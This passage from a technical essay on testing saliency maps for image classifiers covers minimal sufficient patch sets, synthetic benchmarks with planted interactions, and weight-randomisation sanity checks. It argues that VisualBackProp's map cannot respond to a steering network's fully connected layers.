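None of these searches guarantees that a set is strictly minimal. The 2018 search by Carter and colleagues guarantees only that removing any single pixel from a set takes the output below the level. Suppose a network computes $x_1(1-|x_2-x_3|)$ and the level is 1. Removing any one of the three pixels lowers the output from 1 to 0, but pixel 1 alone is sufficient. If the search removes pixel 1 first, it returns all three.

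A set of 10 patches has 1,023 smaller subsets, and checking them all takes about a second at 1,000 images per second. The same check takes 17 minutes for 20 patches and 12 days for 30. If adding patches never lowers the output, testing each single removal is enough, but adding patches may lower an image classifier's output.

Logic-based explanations have rigorous definitions, but computing them requires strict assumptions that image classifiers don't meet. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) proves that causal explanations are equivalent to logic-based ones and have the same formal properties. Algorithms can look for causal explanations just by running the network on altered images. The paper also defines explanations with a minimum confidence, including "1-complete" ones, which the network classifies with the same confidence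 as the original image.

These proofs make clear what a sufficient or necessary part of an image is. They don't reduce the computation an exhaustive check requires, and they can't show that the network relies on the same part when the rest of the image is visible. Listing every minimal set may also be infeasible. If a network needs 10 of an image's 49 patches and any 10 will do, there are 8.2 billion minimal sufficient sets.

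### Comparing the sets with the map

An engineer can add this search to the VisualBackProp experiment, using the same 500 road images, 100-patch grid and three baselines. The highlighted set $H$ is again the 10 patches with the highest average saliency.

1. Define a set as sufficient if the steering angle stays within 1 degree of the original. Leave out images where the baseline alone meets this condition, because no patches are needed there.
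2. Remove $H$. If the angle stays within 1 degree, there is a sufficient set outside $H$.
3. Search backwards from the full image without using the map, always removing the patch whose loss keeps the angle closest to the original. The first set takes 5,050 runs.
4. Exclude each patch of that set in turn and search again. Any other minimal set must lack at least one of these patches, so at least one of the searches could find it. For a set of 10 patches, this takes 49,500 runs per image and baseline, or about 21 hours for the whole experiment.
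5. Check every subset of the smaller sets, and keep only sets that are sufficient under at least two baselines. Opposite steering errors can cancel, so some sets will give the right angle by accident.
6. For each remaining set $S$, calculate the share that lies in the highlighted set, $|S\cap H|/|S|$. Do the same for connected control sets of 10 patches.

For a random choice of 10 patches, the average share is 0.1. In the network with two pairs, where $H$ contains pixels 1 and 3, the share is ½ for both sufficient sets, which suggests that the map has mixed the two sets.

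Even complete overlap can't show that the patches interact, because a plain sum also has sufficient sets. The engineer therefore needs to compare the effect of each set with the separate effects of its patches on the baseline image:

$$v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\big(v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\big)$$

This is the sum of the dividends of every group of two or more patches in $S$. It is 1 for pixels 1 and 2 in the example and 0 for any plain sum. A value near zero isn't conclusive, since positive and negative dividends can cancel.

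| Reading | Overlap that supports it | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Region reading | At least one sufficient set lies almost entirely in $H$, and the share is clearly higher than for the control sets | Removing $H$ changes the angle more than removing the control sets. If it doesn't, another sufficient set may be replacing $H$ |
| Interaction reading | At least one sufficient set lies almost entirely in $H$ | The sum of dividends for that set is clearly different from zero under several baselines |
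| Grouping reading | $H$ contains several sufficient sets, and a rule fixed in advance divides the map into the same sets | The patches in each set interact, and the rule matches the sets better on this map than on an edge detector's map |

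## Test the method on networks whose answer is known

With a real steering network, an engineer can only compare the saliency map with other measurements, each of which depends on a baseline, a patch size or a search. Researchers can avoid this by designing the images and the network so that they know in advance which parts of an image act together, then checking whether the map shows those groups.

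### Four marks in two pairs

A small design is enough to test the grouping reading. Each image has room for four identical marks, such as white crosses, at the corners of a square. A1 and A2 are at the top, and B1 and B2 are below them. AND(A1,A2) is 1 if both marks are present and 0 otherwise. One network computes AND(A1,A2) + AND(B1,B2), so the rows of the square form its pairs. Another computes AND(A1,B1) + AND(A2,B2), so the columns do. These are the two four-pixel networks from earlier, with marks in place of pixels. With all four marks present, they compare as follows:

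| | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Single effect of each mark | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each mark | ½ | ½ |
| Joint effect of A1 and A2 | 1 | 2 |
| Joint effect of A1 and B1 | 2 | 1 |
| Interaction of A1 and A2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction of A1 and B1 | 0 | 1 |

The networks differ only when two marks are missing at once, so only a method that reports values for pairs can pass. The pairwise removal test passes with 11 runs: one for the full image, four for single marks and six for pairs. If the test doesn't recover the planted pairs, the engineer has made a mistake in the patches or the baseline and should fix it before testing a real network.

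VisualBackProp is certain to fail one version of this test. Suppose the convolutional layers only detect the marks, and the fully connected layers combine them. Swapping the connections of A2 and B1 in the fully connected layers turns the first network into the second. VisualBackProp never reads those connections, so its map stays exactly the same. A trained network might combine the marks in its convolutional layers instead, and the maps could then differ, so trained networks need a test of their own:

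1. Draw each mark with a probability of ½, independently of the others, on varied backgrounds. All 16 combinations are then equally common, and no mark predicts another.
2. Train ten networks from different random starts for each of the three possible pairings (rows, columns and diagonals).
3. Run every network on new images of all 16 combinations, and discard any network whose output departs from the planted rule by more than 0.05.
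4. Compute the map for images with all four marks, and use a rule fixed in advance to read one of the three pairings off it.
5. Repeat step 4 with an edge detector.

Guessing would give the right pairing for 10 of the 30 networks on average. The chance of guessing 15 or more correctly is less than 5 percent.

Step 3 is necessary because a network can give correct answers without using the planted rule. If every training image had either all four marks or none, a network could answer correctly using only A1. Checking all 16 combinations rules this out. An interaction combines four outputs, so if each is within 0.05 of the rule, the interaction is within 0.2 of its planted value. These checks also avoid the usual problem with baselines, because an image without a mark resembles the network's training images.

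We know which marks matter to the network, but not which pixels within each mark. A network could recognise a cross by its centre alone, in which case a map that highlighted only the centres would be correct.

### What the published benchmarks test

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, made small black images that can each contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, which gives 12 combinations. One of their seven tasks is an AND, in which the correct answer is 1 only if both boxes are present. They trained a convolutional network on all 12 combinations and checked its accuracy on new images of each. Some combinations differ in a single object, so this check shows which objects change the network's answer.

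Kim and colleagues counted a map as successful if more than half of its saliency lay on the relevant objects. When only one object mattered, most methods averaged above half. In the five tasks with more complex rules, most averages were below half. Only a version of LRP succeeded for every combination they scored, and only on the AND task. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object, whatever the rule.

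This benchmark tests whether a map shows which pixels belong to a group, but not whether it separates one group from another, because the two boxes form the only group. For an image with both boxes, the correct map would also be the same if the network only added up the boxes.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) includes a purer interaction. In its XOR task, each image of 64 by 64 pixels contains a T-shaped and an L-shaped figure at fixed positions, and each figure is either brighter or darker than the background. Images in which both figures are brighter or both are darker form one class, and the rest form the other. All four combinations are equally common, so a network that used only one figure would be right half the time. Clark and colleagues' fully connected and convolutional networks were right at least 99.9 percent of the time, which is strong evidence that they combined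 the figures.

An engineer could confirm this by reversing the brightness of the figures. If the output is the probability of the original class, reversing one figure should lower it from 1 to 0, while reversing both should leave it at 1. The interaction is then 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen saliency methods with four maps that don't use the network: two edge filters, random noise and the image itself. They measured how much of each map's total importance lay on the figures, and how far the rest would have to move to get there. No method was best overall. On the XOR task with a smooth-noise background, the Laplace edge filter beat nearly every saliency method, probably because the figures had much sharper edges than the background. When only the planted objects have sharp outlines, a map can score well by finding outlines, even if it reflects nothing about the network.

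Even a perfect score on the XOR task would not show that a method detects interactions. In the benchmark's linear task, each image contains either the T or the L, and a weighted sum of pixels can tell them apart, so the task needs no interaction. Clark and colleagues count the pixels at both positions as important, because a missing figure is as informative as a present one. The correct set of pixels is therefore the same as in the XOR task, which depends entirely on interaction.

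The benchmark also defines importance by the data, not the network. Suppose pixel 1 contains a signal of 1 plus noise of 0.5, and pixel 2 contains only the same noise. A network can recover the signal by computing 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Pixel 2 is unrelated to the class, so Clark and colleagues would count any importance a map gives it as an error. But removing it changes the output from 1 to 1.5, so a faithful map should highlight it. Smooth backgrounds, which contain many such pixels, lowered the scores in most cases. Some of that decline may reflect maps that correctly showed what the network used.

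Newer image benchmarks still test only whether a map finds the right location. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reuses the images from Clark and colleagues and adds brain scans with artificial lesions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, which should be harder for an edge filter because the scenes are full of edges. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes another approach, in which each image is a mosaic of patches from several classes.

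Two other projects come closer to what a test of grouping needs, although neither is an image benchmark with planted pairs. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses handcrafted models because different models can fit the same data, so knowing the data isn't enough to know the correct explanation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) scores pairs, but for tables of numbers. One of its planted functions is $x_1+x_2+5x_3x_4$, with every feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct local interaction of the last two features is $5(x_3-0.5)(x_4-0.5)$, which is 0.8 if both are 0.9 and −0.8 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1. The study tests each method on the function itself and then on a model fitted to data from it. Errors in the first test come from the method, while errors in the second can also come from the model. The four-mark design would apply this kind of scoring to images.

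### Replacing the trained weights

Another test, which needs no planted answer, is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and check whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this layer by layer from the output until the whole network was random. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest. If a map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned in the randomised layers.

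The gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, produced almost the same maps throughout. However, passing is not evidence that a method identifies groups. If each AND in the two four-mark networks is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the gradient is 1 for every mark in both networks, so it doesn't show which marks act together.

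Results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. A bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the maps after they randomised several blocks of layers. But the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which keeps the outlines of the image in the map. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left this multiplication out of Integrated Gradients. The maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half as high as with the multiplication.

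In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on correct labels can't explain how images relate to labels.

### Why VisualBackProp cannot react to the fully connected layers

Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the last convolutional layer for the image $x$, and let $g$ be the function computed by the fully connected layers, so that the network's output is $g(\phi(x))$. VisualBackProp computes its map from the activations of the convolutional layers, which do not depend on $g$ once training is over. Replacing $g$ with any other function therefore leaves the map unchanged.

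In the 2016 steering network, $\phi(x)$ has 128 × 17 = 2,176 values, and the fully connected layers have about 2.75 million weights. Randomising all these weights would not change the map. Neither would reversing the sign of the last layer's weights, so that the car steers left instead of right, or setting them to zero, so that it ignores the road. No one seems to have published results of the randomisation test on VisualBackProp, but the test isn't needed for these layers.

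A defender could fairly reply that a steering network has a single output, so there are no classes to tell apart. The common complaint that saliency methods give nearly the same map for every class, known as class insensitivity, therefore doesn't apply. A map of the regions the network uses might also reasonably stay the same when left and right are reversed. And the fully connected layers do affect the map indirectly, because they shape the convolutional weights during training.

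This reply doesn't cover the case in which the last layer's weights are zero, or the more realistic case in which the convolutional layers respond to parked cars but the fully connected layers give those activations almost no weight. VisualBackProp would still highlight the cars. The reply fails entirely for the traffic-sign network that Bojarski and colleagues trained, because that network has 43 classes and VisualBackProp produces one map for all of them.

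An experiment on the convolutional layers would be informative. An engineer could randomise them one at a time and compare the change in the map with the change in the steering angle. Training the network on shuffled steering angles would be a further test, because it changes the convolutional weights as well.

### Other rules that ignore later layers

Some methods start from the output but lose information about it on the way back to the input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for passing relevance back through the layers. Of those they tested, only DeepLIFT passed the randomisation test. The others, including guided backpropagation and several common versions of LRP, gave maps nearly independent of the later layers.

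For rules that pass back only positive contributions, they prove why this happens. These rules multiply the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries, and long products of such matrices usually approach a matrix that sends every input in the same direction. Suppose that at every layer, two neurons each keep two thirds of their relevance and pass one third to the other's position. Starting with all the relevance on the first neuron gives (0.67, 0.33) after one layer and (0.502, 0.498) after five. Starting with all of it on the second neuron gives (0.498, 0.502) after five layers, so by then the starting point hardly affects the result.

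Class insensitivity follows directly. On VGG-16, one of these LRP rules gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. The basic LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions, doesn't have this problem. (Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised. The finding about later layers still stands.)

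VisualBackProp has a similar structure. It multiplies non-negative activations and spreads them with kernels whose weights are all 1, so the deeper convolutional layers may affect its map less than the shallow ones. Sixt and colleagues found that small kernels slow this loss of influence, so it is unclear how much the loss matters for VisualBackProp.

Other theoretical work explains why such maps look convincing. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a small random network with enough filters, whichever output it starts from. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends this result to a wider family of rules, including the positive-only version of LRP.

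A two-pixel image can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, and so can each neuron's weights. ReLU switches off the neurons whose arrows point more than 90 degrees from the image. Suppose three neurons remain, with arrows of equal length that point 45 degrees to the left of the image, straight along it and 45 degrees to the right. The signals passed back to them from the output are −1, 1 and 1. The plain gradient adds up the arrows with these signs and points about 55 degrees from the image. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal, so its result is only 22.5 degrees from the image. With many neurons pointing in all directions, the remaining errors average out and the map looks like the image.

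Zheng and colleagues prove that this alignment can carry over from one layer to the layer below, at least when the neurons' weights are at right angles to one another and equally large. They conclude that the maps show the input information a network uses for its decision. This overstates the result, because their first theorem is about random networks, which have learned nothing. It better supports the view that a map can look sensible without reflecting any learned behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply to VisualBackProp, which sends nothing back from the output.

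### Objections to randomisation as a test

The randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods, partly because a map can pass it by being noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, note that two maps of pure noise have almost no structural similarity, so a method that produces noise gets an excellent score. When the researchers covered parts of the image, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, even though guided backpropagation does worse on the randomisation test.

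Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after the upper layers are randomised. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, then $g(\phi(x))$ can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. In one of their photographs, the surface of a lake was irrelevant both before and after they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16. In ResNet-34, randomising a layer often left the outputs similar, because some connections skip that layer.

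This argument explains why dark areas should stay dark, so it is a good defence of maps that change only a little. It doesn't defend a map that can't change, because $\phi$ can respond strongly to a pixel that $g$ ignores, and a faithful map would then have to darken that pixel when $g$ replaces the trained layers.

The result can also depend on the images. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, even a random network can only respond to the digit, so the maps of a trained and a random network may look alike even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise what had been added. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network.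 They judged the maps by eye from examples, but their results still weaken the case for rejecting a method because it failed on ordinary images.

Their images would work well for testing VisualBackProp. If the two networks are trained separately, their convolutional layers may learn to respond to different objects, and the maps could differ as they should. But if they share their convolutional layers and differ only in the fully connected ones, VisualBackProp must give both the same map, even though one network responds to the digit and the other to the shape beside it.
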